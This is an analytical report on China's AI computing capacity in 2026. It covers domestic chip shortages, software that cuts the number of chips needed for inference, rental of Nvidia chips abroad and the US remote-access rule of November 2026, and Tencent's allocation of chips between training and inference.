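In 2026, most companies used Chinese-made chips largely for inference, but Meituan also used them for pretraining. Zhipu and Meituan show that whether companies also train on these chips depends partly on scale and effort. Zhipu's inference cluster has twice as many chips as Meituan used for pretraining, but they may not be the right chip model or have fast enough links for a single large training run.

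### Limits on supply

Chinese chipmakers can't produce enough chips for either inference or training. Sources cited by AsiaOne say domestic production can't keep up with demand, but the article gives no output figures. The known deployments are a small share of the country's total capacity. If Zhipu's 100,000 chips, Meituan's 50,000 and ByteDance's planned 50,000 Iluvatar chips were all as fast as a 910C, they would provide 150 EFLOPS, about 6% of China's AI computing capacity in July 2026.

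The main limit is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding its output. US rules also make it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. In November Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and was steering them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are over a decade old. Chips made with these processes hold far fewer transistors in the same area and would struggle to compete with a 910C.

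Another bottleneck for AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Tom's Hardware reported, apparently in late 2025, that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC were exploring production of it but that no large supply had appeared. A shortage especially hurts inference because memory bandwidth limits decode. Chipmakers can't avoid the shortage by building simpler inference-only chips, unless those chips mostly do prefill.

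The shortage has led the government to intervene. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were overseeing the allocation of scarce high-end chips and giving priority to Chinese products. Beijing had also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Some companies therefore use Ascend chips because they have to, so their purchases are little evidence of whether they wanted more inference or more training.

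More supply is planned, but much of it will come late. DeepSeek intends to build a cluster of 160,000 Chinese chips in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which Bloomberg reported would start operating in stages between late 2027 and early 2028. According to projections made for the US Congress and cited by Graylin and colleagues, China will not make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 until 2028.

### The budget shift of December 2026

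On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. New US limits on renting Nvidia chips abroad had put their Nvidia spending plans in doubt. Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its budget. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, or $4.2 billion according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Alibaba would spend more on T-Head, and ByteDance would spend more on its own chips and on Huawei and Cambricon. The companies had not settled the amounts, and all the details come from unnamed sources.

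Spending money on Chinese-made chips instead of rented foreign capacity could push the companies further towards inference. Chinese developers rented foreign capacity largely to train their most advanced models, so part of this money would have paid for training. If a company spends it on chips that it can use efficiently only for inference, its training capacity will grow less than planned. New spending would then shift towards inference because of the kinds of chips available, not because of customer demand.

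Zhong expects the opposite effect because Chinese chips could take over online services and free high-end chips for developing new models, much as H20s can free H800s. This works only for companies that still serve users on chips suitable for training, and only if demand doesn't absorb the extra capacity first. The rationing of 2026 makes the second condition look hard to meet.

Half of Tencent's planned Nvidia spending, 15 billion yuan, would buy about 50 EFLOPS at the unit cost in Zhipu's plan. That is equivalent to 66,000 910Cs, more chips than Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. Tencent could afford to build a large training cluster from Chinese chips, but it would have to compete for them with Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

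## Software that lowers the number of chips needed for inference

The number of chips a service needs depends on how many tokens its users want and how many tokens each chip can produce. Chinese companies can't easily get more chips, but they can get more tokens out of each one by changing the serving software or the model. Most of the methods are widely known. In September 虎嗅网 described mixture of experts, low-precision numbers and KV-cache improvements as a common direction for the industry.

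### Mixture of experts and low-precision numbers

Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters per token, so it does about 3% of the arithmetic that a standard model of the same size would.

The saving in chips is smaller because spreading tokens among experts makes batching less effective. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, illustrates this with Mixtral 8x22B, which has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, an A100 must process about 156 tokens for every 16-bit parameter it fetches. If 156 users are waiting for their next token, each expert receives only 39 tokens on average, so the chip uses at most 25% of its arithmetic capacity. Full use would take 624 simultaneous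 users, whose KV caches may not fit in memory.

The chips also have to hold all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the memory needed. At 16 bits per parameter, V4-Pro would fill the entire memory of five eight-chip H100 machines and leave no room for KV caches. At 4 bits it needs only two machines, and each decode step reads a quarter as many bytes. Such coarse rounding can make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek applied it during post-training to let the model adjust.

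Four-bit parameters help decode much more than prefill. V4's experts multiply 4-bit parameters by 8-bit numbers, and according to *DeepSeek-V4*, current chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at it.

### Smaller and reusable KV caches

The size of the KV cache often determines how many users a chip can serve at once. If a chip has 40 GB left after loading its share of the model and each conversation's cache takes 2 GB, it can hold 20 conversations. Shrinking each cache to a tenth of its size makes room for 200, and the chip can then use each parameter it fetches for ten times as many users.

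V4 achieves about that reduction for very long contexts. Some of its layers merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and look up only a selection of the merged entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all of them. DeepSeek also stores most of each entry at 8 bits instead of 16, which nearly halves its size. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of V3.2's, and the smaller V4-Flash's is 7%.

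Services also reduce prefill computation by reusing caches, for example when an agent resends the earlier steps of its task. DeepSeek keeps these caches on disk, which holds far more than a chip's memory.

Caching can greatly reduce the cost of an agent's input. According to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026), Tencent's Hy4 flash, a small model released in November, costs 0.5 yuan per million input tokens, or 0.02 yuan if they are in the cache. The 50-step coding agent in the earlier example reads 2.95 million tokens, 96% of them repeats. Its input would cost 1.48 yuan without caching and 0.11 yuan if every repeat came from the cache.

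### Different chips for different stages

An operator with both H800s and H20s can save chips by running prefill and decode on separate machines. Suppose a service needs 100 H800s, half for prefill and half for decode. The table shows how many H20s the same work would take. It scales prefill by arithmetic speed, where the H20 has 15% of the H800's, and decode by memory bandwidth, where it has 119%.

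| Chips used | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s only | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| H20s only | 334 | 42 | 376 |
| H800s for prefill, H20s for decode | 50 | 42 | 92 |

The mixed service needs about a quarter as many chips as the one with only H20s. But it uses 50 H800s, which could otherwise be used to train models.

MegaScale-Infer, built by Zhu and colleagues, goes further and splits decode itself. Larger batches make the experts more efficient but not attention, which reads a separate KV cache for each user. MegaScale-Infer therefore runs several copies of attention on one group of chips and sends all their tokens to a shared set of experts on another. In the Mixtral example, four copies serving 156 users each would together give each expert the 156 tokens it needs.

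The attention chips and expert chips would spend much of their time waiting for each other if they handled one batch at a time. MegaScale-Infer therefore divides user requests into smaller batches, so that the attention chips can work on one while the expert chips work on another. Using two batches instead of one raised output 1.9-fold. Adding a third batch, which keeps the chips busy while data crosses the network, raised output by another 10–38%.

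Zhu and colleagues tested the system on three models with 132 to 317 billion parameters and compared its decode speed with that of two widely used serving programs.

| Hardware and model | Measure | Gain over vLLM | Gain over TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere chips (the A100's generation), two smaller models | Tokens per chip | 2.56× | 1.28× |
| Ampere chips, largest model | Tokens per chip | 7.11× | 1.90× |
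| H20s for attention and L40S cards for experts, best result | Tokens per unit of hardware cost | 3.24× | 1.86× |

In the last row, the rival programs ran on H20s alone. The L40S is an Nvidia card with more arithmetic power than the H20 but less memory and slower links. The RTX PRO cards that Chinese companies ordered in October 2026 have similar strengths and weaknesses, so they could probably do the same job. A company short of H20s could then reserve the H20s it has for attention.

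The gains may be smaller in current services. The rival programs were versions from about two years ago, and the requests were short, with medians of 571 input tokens and 159 output tokens. Agents send far longer prompts, which require more computation for attention, so running the experts efficiently saves a smaller share of the total.

Splitting a model among more chips also creates more traffic between them. DeepSeek hides much of the transfer time by dividing the experts into groups, so that chips can compute one group while the tokens for the next are being sent. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reinforcement-learning rollouts up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for about 6 trillion operations a second. An H20 at its full 8-bit speed would therefore need about 48 GB/s,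 or about 5% of its 900 GB/s.

### Sharing chips among rarely used models

Cloud companies also waste chips by reserving them for models that few customers use. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, examined Model Studio, where Alibaba Cloud sells access to thousands of models. In a sample of 779 models on about 30,000 chips, the least popular 94% of models received 1.35% of requests but took up 17.7% of the chips, or about 5,300.

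Memory limits how many models can share a chip. An 80 GB chip has room for at most two models with 14 billion 16-bit parameters. A service can keep other models in ordinary computer memory and load them when a customer requests them, but earlier systems switched models only after finishing a request. Because answers take a long time to write, many models are in use at any moment. If requests for each model arrive at random, averaging λ per second, and take T seconds to serve, the expected share of models in use is 1 − e^(−λT). Alibaba's averages of 0.037 requests per second for each model and 16.79 seconds per request give a share of about 46%. A hundred such models would need about 46 chips to serve 3.7 requests per second in total.

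Aegaeon, the system described in the paper, can switch models in the middle of an answer. It pauses one model, moves its KV cache to ordinary memory, loads another model and later returns to the first. The user may not notice the pause if the service has a small reserve of text left to display. Switching could take tens of seconds without optimization, but Xiang and colleagues cut the delay by up to 97%, to less than a second. Aegaeon reuses parts of the program already running, keeps parameters in ordinary memory and often loads the next model in advance.

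The tests of Aegaeon used 16 H800s, six for prefill and ten for decode, and mainly models of 6 to 14 billion parameters. The target was to deliver 90% of tokens on time, with up to 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. Aegaeon served up to 70 models on the ten decode chips. When the limits were tightened to 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, it no longer beat a system that keeps two models permanently on each chip.

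Xiang and colleagues report that a trial in Alibaba's Model Studio cut the number of H20s needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213, but the trial covered only 47 models. Of these, 28 could each fit on one chip and 19 needed four chips each, so a single copy of every model would have taken 104 chips. Alibaba had originally used more than eleven times that number, although the models together received fewer than two requests a second on average. Most of those chips were presumably spare capacity for sudden demand and failures, and much of the saving probably came from letting the models share that capacity. A company that kept fewer spare copies would save less.

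The rise in utilisation doesn't fully explain the cut in the number of chips. Before the change, average utilisation was 13% on the least busy set of chips and 34% on the busiest. Afterwards it was 48%, which is 1.4 to 3.6 times as high, while the number of chips fell by a factor of 5.6. The two results could still be compatible if larger batches got more work out of each busy chip, or if the two sets measured beforehand were unusual.

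The 979 chips saved were about 3% of the 30,000 in the sample. The same percentage cut across all 5,300 chips that served rarely used models would free about 4,400, or 15% of the sample. Popular models, which use most of the chips, have much less idle capacity to share. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has deployed Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio.

### Hy4 flash and the cost of a task

Hy4 flash combines several of these methods. Tencent released it on 16 November 2026 and reported that it cost one twentieth as much per task as the company's larger model, Hy4. The table compares the two models. The size listed for Hy4 is the one Tencent (2026) gave for the preview version, and the final version is the same size.

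| | Hy4 | Hy4 flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 770 billion | 224 billion | 3.4× |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 12 billion | 4.1× |
| KV cache | – | – | 6× |
| Price per million input tokens | 6 yuan | 0.5 yuan | 12× |
| Price per million cached input tokens | 0.3 yuan | 0.02 yuan | 15× |
| Price per million output tokens | 18 yuan | 2 yuan | 9× |
| Cost per task | – | – | 20× |

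Tencent measured the cost per task on WorkIndex, its own test set of eight kinds of work, such as making slides, editing documents and repairing spreadsheets. Hy4 flash cost an eighth as much per task on this test as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 flash，单任务成本降至Hy4二十分之一*. Tencent chose the tasks and ran the comparison, so the results may not hold for other companies' workloads.

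The saving in chips is probably less than 20-fold. Tencent says reinforcement learning shortened flash's output by about half. Together with using a quarter of the active parameters, that would reduce the arithmetic for writing an answer about eightfold. Memory reads could fall further, by about 14-fold, if Tencent runs Hy4 at 8 bits per parameter and flash at 4, because flash's parameters would then take up about a seventh of the space and its output is about half as long. The 20-fold figure is closer to the combined effect of the lower prices and shorter output, so Tencent may have calculated it from prices rather than chip time.

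Flash is also weaker than Hy4. It scored 52.2 points to Hy4's 56.2 in a comparison where Hy4 cost about 24 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) reports that 85 users rated flash close to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in a blind test of 259 everyday tasks. Customers with harder work may stay with Hy4. Tencent also trained flash by distillation from Hy4, so it still had to train the large model first.

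### Whether the savings return chips to training

If demand stayed the same, better software would free chips that a company could use for training. But cheaper tokens can increase demand, which economists call a rebound effect. If the chip time per token falls to a tenth and usage triples, the service needs 70% fewer chips. If usage rises 16-fold, it needs 60% more.

Hy4 flash processed over 50 trillion tokens on its first day, and its first-day use in WorkBuddy was ten times that of Hy4 preview, according to IT168. Flash needs about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as the preview, so if the two models had similar cache rates, its first day in WorkBuddy took about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as the preview's. This is only a rough measure of rebound, because WorkBuddy had probably grown since the preview came out in August, and some of the traffic must have moved from larger models,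 which freed chips there. Flash was also free in WorkBuddy until the end of November.

Demand also grew strongly in spring 2026, when Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu were raising prices, so the spread of agents probably explains more of that growth than cheaper tokens do. The MiniMax engineer who said lower prices had increased usage did not estimate the effect.

Companies can also use the savings to improve their service. DeepSeek used V4's smaller cache to make million-token contexts a routine feature. A cache a tenth of the size saves no memory if users then have conversations ten times as long. By November, DeepSeek was restricting long conversations because it lacked computing power.

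Doubao's token use rose at least tenfold in a year, while China's AI computing capacity roughly tripled. If ByteDance's capacity grew at the national rate, the change in the share it needed for inference would have depended heavily on the efficiency gain, as follows.

| Increase in tokens per chip | Inference share at the start | Inference share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 40% | 64% |
| 3.2× | 40% | 40% |
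| 5× | 40% | 26% |

The starting share is an assumption, and ByteDance's actual efficiency gain is unknown. If efficiency had doubled, ByteDance would have had to shift a lot of capacity to inference, whereas a fivefold gain would have left more capacity for training despite the growth in use.

Despite its savings, Tencent, at least, does not plan to build less. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that the company's cash payments for capital investment should stay near their peak through 2027. Its president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call two days after flash's release that the new infrastructure could both train models and generate tokens. But according to 卫夕指北's *小微日活3000万* (2026), he also said on the call that new US limits on rented foreign chips would delay the next Hunyuan model while leaving inference unaffected for now. Tencent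 apparently did not expect chips freed from inference to make up for the lost training capacity soon.

The type of chip also matters. The 979 H20s that Aegaeon saved would be of little use for pretraining, since a run the size of V4-Pro's would need at least 24,000 of them to finish in 90 days. They would be more useful for reinforcement-learning rollouts. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that runs rollouts on serving chips, so a company could use spare serving capacity for training without rebuilding its clusters.

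Faster serving software speeds up reinforcement learning even if every chip it frees goes to serving customers. If rollout takes 70% of each training step, DeepSeek's best reported speed-up of 1.96 times would shorten the whole step by about a third.

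## Training on rented chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

By 2025, several Chinese companies were doing their most demanding training on advanced Nvidia chips rented in foreign data centres, while serving Chinese users from chips at home. Counts of chips bought in China therefore overstate the shift away from training, because they include the chips used for most of the inference but leave out those used for much of the training.

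### Why training moved abroad

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted who could buy advanced chips but not who could rent them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

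Chinese companies still couldn't freely own advanced chips abroad. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that exporters needed a licence to send them to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. Chinese companies usually leased the chips from a foreign owner instead, which Tom's Hardware described as legal as long as the owner also managed the hardware.

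Engineers can train a model on distant servers because they only have to send in the data, supervise the run and collect the parameters. In March 2025, according to *中国AI大迁徙*, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. Sending the data over the network might have taken months, but the parameters they planned to bring home took up only a few hundred gigabytes. Asia Times, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the trip did not appear to violate any law. Later teams logged in to foreign clusters from their offices in China.

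Unlike training, inference involves exchanging messages with users all day, and it runs well enough on the H20s and Chinese chips that companies could get at home.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the newspaper's sources described a steady move offshore since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. If the restriction caused the move, either companies had been counting on H20s for some of their training, or they needed their H800s for serving once H20s stopped arriving. DeepSeek, however, kept its main training in China.

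Much of this capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Data centres there had 10 megawatts of computing equipment running in 2021 and more than 900 at the end of 2025. ByteDance is the largest customer of the Chinese-funded operators. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (August 2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

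Tencent's largest reported overseas lease was with the US company Oracle. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent would rent about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centres for $7 billion over five years. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Tencent's executives had said newly acquired capacity would go first to training larger models and later to inference. Neither company confirmed the deal or named the chips.

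The price is about $1.60 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation, pretraining a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes about 11 million H100-hours, which would cost about $17 million at that rate. If Tencent's chips were as fast as H100s, 100,000 of them could finish the job in under five days. A run of that size is cheap for a hyperscaler, so the obstacle is getting the chips.

### Estimates of total rented capacity

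Three estimates put the rented total at around a million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips to H100s by their peak arithmetic speed. The most detailed is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk in April 2026. Zakaria assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or suspected cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones and ran a simulation, which gave a median of 1,026,000 and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty was the size of a cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor.

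*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. The upper bound is far above any reported figure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated about 1 million by the end of 2026, three quarters of it in Southeast Asia.

The agreement between the estimates is only limited evidence that they are accurate, since at least the first two rely on press reports of large deals. Both would be too low if those reports miss many smaller rentals. Zakaria heard many stories of Chinese customers seeking capacity from smaller cloud companies but could not tell how often they succeeded.

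ChinaTalk's figures also show how much a count of chips in China leaves out.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

If companies use 30% of the chips in China and 80% of the rented chips abroad for training, inference takes 70% of the capacity in China but only 52% of the combined total. Training takes the other 1.37 million or so of the 2.84 million H100-equivalents. Both training shares are assumptions, and the true share abroad could be well below 80% because some rented chips serve foreign users or run recommendation systems.

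ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use the rented capacity for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that latency between China and a foreign data centre should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader is right about latency if all the chips for a run are at one site, because they exchange time-sensitive data within that site. Latency would matter for a run spread over distant sites, and a million rented chips in dozens of places can't act as one cluster. But several of the reported leases each cover enough chips to train a big model.

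### What the rule requires

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this channel when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments.

The rule requires a company to get a licence before it exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese. BIS will review applications case by case.

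"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power used in export controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster between two neighbouring buildings.

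The rule also covers changes of use. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat should work best on operators that want to buy more US hardware to expand or replace their chips.

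The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems, can presumably keep renting chips for that work.

Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies regardless of who will use the chips, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the exporter files certain reports. Oracle could still equip a data centre in Malaysia without this country licence, but it would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of the centre's capacity to Tencent. The limit on Chinese customers applies worldwide, so Oracle could not avoid it by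 moving to Norway or Japan.

The rule applies the same limit to training and inference. The aim stated in its summary is to stop Chinese companies from using US chips to train advanced models, but its background section refers to the "training or running" of models, and the limit is based on how much computing power a customer can use, whatever the model is doing. Only recommender systems get different treatment. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Singapore to serve users in Indonesia faces the same limit as one that rents them for pretraining.

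### What 12 million TPP allows

At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the limit is about 760 chips. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they could perform

760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is roughly half the compute Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model of January 2025, and about a quarter of the pretraining compute of V4-Pro. Pretraining V4-Pro on 760 H100s would take just over a year. The 40% utilization rate is also generous. At the 15–35% Epoch AI assumed for pretraining, the chips would perform only 0.9 to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. For comparison, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model from which it developed R1.

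Smaller jobs are still possible on 760 H100s. The Shenzhen project that post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend chips used about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which that many H100s could perform in about ten hours at 40% utilisation. A company could also use the H100s for experiments or for training small models.

The limit allows a modest inference service. At the speeds DeepSeek reached when serving V3 and R1 on H800s, 760 H100s would generate about 100 billion tokens a day. That might be enough for a company's customers in one foreign market, though not for a service as large as Doubao. TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, so an operator could instead rent 760 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s but 43% more bandwidth.

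The rule will probably reduce training more than inference, even though it treats them alike. A company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and serve users from all of them. For pretraining, the ten sites would have to exchange results throughout the run, which would be slow and would probably make them "linked". Chinese companies also have alternatives for inference at home, where most of their users are.

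The known leases were far above the limit. In the table, each B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, counts as 2.5 H100s, a ratio ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the details of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, and of Tencent's Japanese deal, and *中国AI大迁徙* describes the Norwegian lease.

| Customer | Place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit |
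|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 5,750 | 8 |
| ByteDance | Norway | 2,304 B200 | 5,760 | 8 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | 49 |
| Tencent (cancelled) | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | 100,000 if equal to H100s | 132 |

At 25% utilisation, INF Tech's cluster of 5,750 H100-equivalents could pretrain V4-Pro in about 80 days, so a lease of this size is not trivial by Chinese standards. Tan considers the cluster large enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too small to train new ones, which may be true of the largest US models. A limit of several thousand H100s would have let companies pretrain a model like V4-Pro abroad within a few months, which the limit of 760 prevents.

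### Cancelled contracts

Some of the contracts were cancelled before the rule took effect. On 4 November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the Tencent lease after US officials raised concerns. Tencent was to pay about 30% of the price, some $2.1 billion, in advance. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*).

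Beijing's industrial policy was also a factor. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited the company and urged it to support Chinese-made chips. As with the H200, the US and Chinese governments both pressured a Chinese company over the same Nvidia hardware.

A day earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave this instruction orally and applied it to new contracts. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia would struggle to find enough other customers. For a large operator, the 49% cap is much looser than the later rule. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the cap would have allowed 4,900 for Chinese customers, compared with the 760 that the rule permits without a licence.

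Moonshot had agreed to pay about $150 million to lease Nvidia B300s, the chips that followed the B200, in an Indonesian data centre from 2027. According to *中国AI大迁徙*, the cluster was reportedly for training its next model, Kimi K4, and Moonshot has since given up the lease. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan worked out at $80,000 per chip, and at that price $150 million would pay for about 1,900 chips. The comparison is loose, because the two contracts may differ in length and the B300 is a newer chip, but it suggests a cluster several times the limit. The article also reports that lenders have frozen loans for some data-centre projects in Southeast Asia.

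Tencent told investors that the new limits would delay its next Hunyuan model but would not affect inference for now, as one would expect if it trained its models abroad and ran them in China. This statement is better evidence of that split than the press reports about leases, because it comes from Tencent's own management.

Losing the rented chips would raise the share of computing capacity used for inference even if no company reassigned any chips. In the earlier illustration, removing all the foreign capacity cuts training capacity by 60%, from 1.37 million H100-equivalents to 545,000, and raises the inference share from 52% to 70%. Companies could offset part of the training loss by moving chips in China from inference to training, which would lower the inference share again but leave them less able to meet demand. The rule is too recent to explain the purchases of inference chips earlier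 in 2026.

### The dispute over enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must enforce the rule, may not have wanted it. BIS normally writes export rules itself and then consults other departments, but its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the text of this rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

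Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and saw it as a sign that the White House had forced the Commerce Department to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had for months blocked action on chip exports and on Megaspeed, a company that built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports both accounts. They come from one side of the argument, and McGuire was inferring the department's motives.

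John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Violations would be hard to detect even if the agency were willing to enforce the rule. Tan, who wrote before the rule came out, cites findings by the US Government Accountability Office that checking hardware shipments already strained BIS's resources. A customer can rent through shell companies, hide its location or divide its work among several providers. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy. The recommender exception is therefore difficult to police, because an operator that doesn't inspect the workload has to trust a customer who says 5,000 chips are being used to recommend videos.

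BIS has put much of the burden on data centres and exporters, which must investigate who owns and controls their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS treats that as a warning sign and may presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. These measures should deter large, visible providers such as Oracle, but will probably do less to deter small operators with complicated ownership.

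The rule also addresses whether earlier rentals were lawful, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside its rules, so operators that relied on those opinions have an argument against any attempt to punish them for older contracts.

Data centres inside the United States may be another gap. Supplying chips to a company in the United States is not an export, even if the company belongs to a foreign group, so BIS has had few tools to control who rents the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House had passed by May 2026, would extend export controls to remote use, wherever the chips are. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent elsewhere because US agencies can more easily gather intelligence on American soil, a risk that may seem more acceptable to them now that their foreign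 contracts need licences.

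## How Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek divide their chips

In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its best chips would go first to training. A general shift from training to inference would suggest the opposite, although the order of priority doesn't show how many chips each use gets. Tencent's executives have also described their priorities on quarterly calls with investors. ByteDance is not publicly traded, so most of what is known about its chips comes from unnamed sources. In early 2025 DeepSeek published the size of its inference fleet on a single day.

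### Tencent

In November 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough chips for internal use, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. Tencent's capital spending had fallen 24% in a year, which management attributed to the supply of AI chips, denying any change of strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Management also said the company had a "sizable reserve" of top chips.

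Lau said in English that when AI chips are scarce, "we actually prioritize internal use" over renting them to cloud customers, according to iTiger's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. He added that cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster. Internal use includes running Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, and its advertising systems, as well as training Hunyuan. Lau did not say how the company divided its internal chips between training and inference.

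A year later the position had changed a great deal.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 13.0 billion yuan | 81.4 billion yuan |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | Between 10% and 20% | 35% |
| Renting chips to customers | Came after internal use | Received more capacity |
| Chips for Tencent's own models | Sufficient | Training affected, next Hunyuan model delayed |

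Tencent also paid for a lot of computing in advance. According to the columnist 卫夕指北, its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments. The prepayments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital spending. Tencent went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash at the end of March to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt at the end of September.

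Lau's 2025 statement may still have been true when he made it. Tencent had not yet launched WorkBuddy and was about to rebuild the infrastructure behind Hunyuan, so a reserve that covered its plans in November 2025 could easily have been too small by mid-2026.

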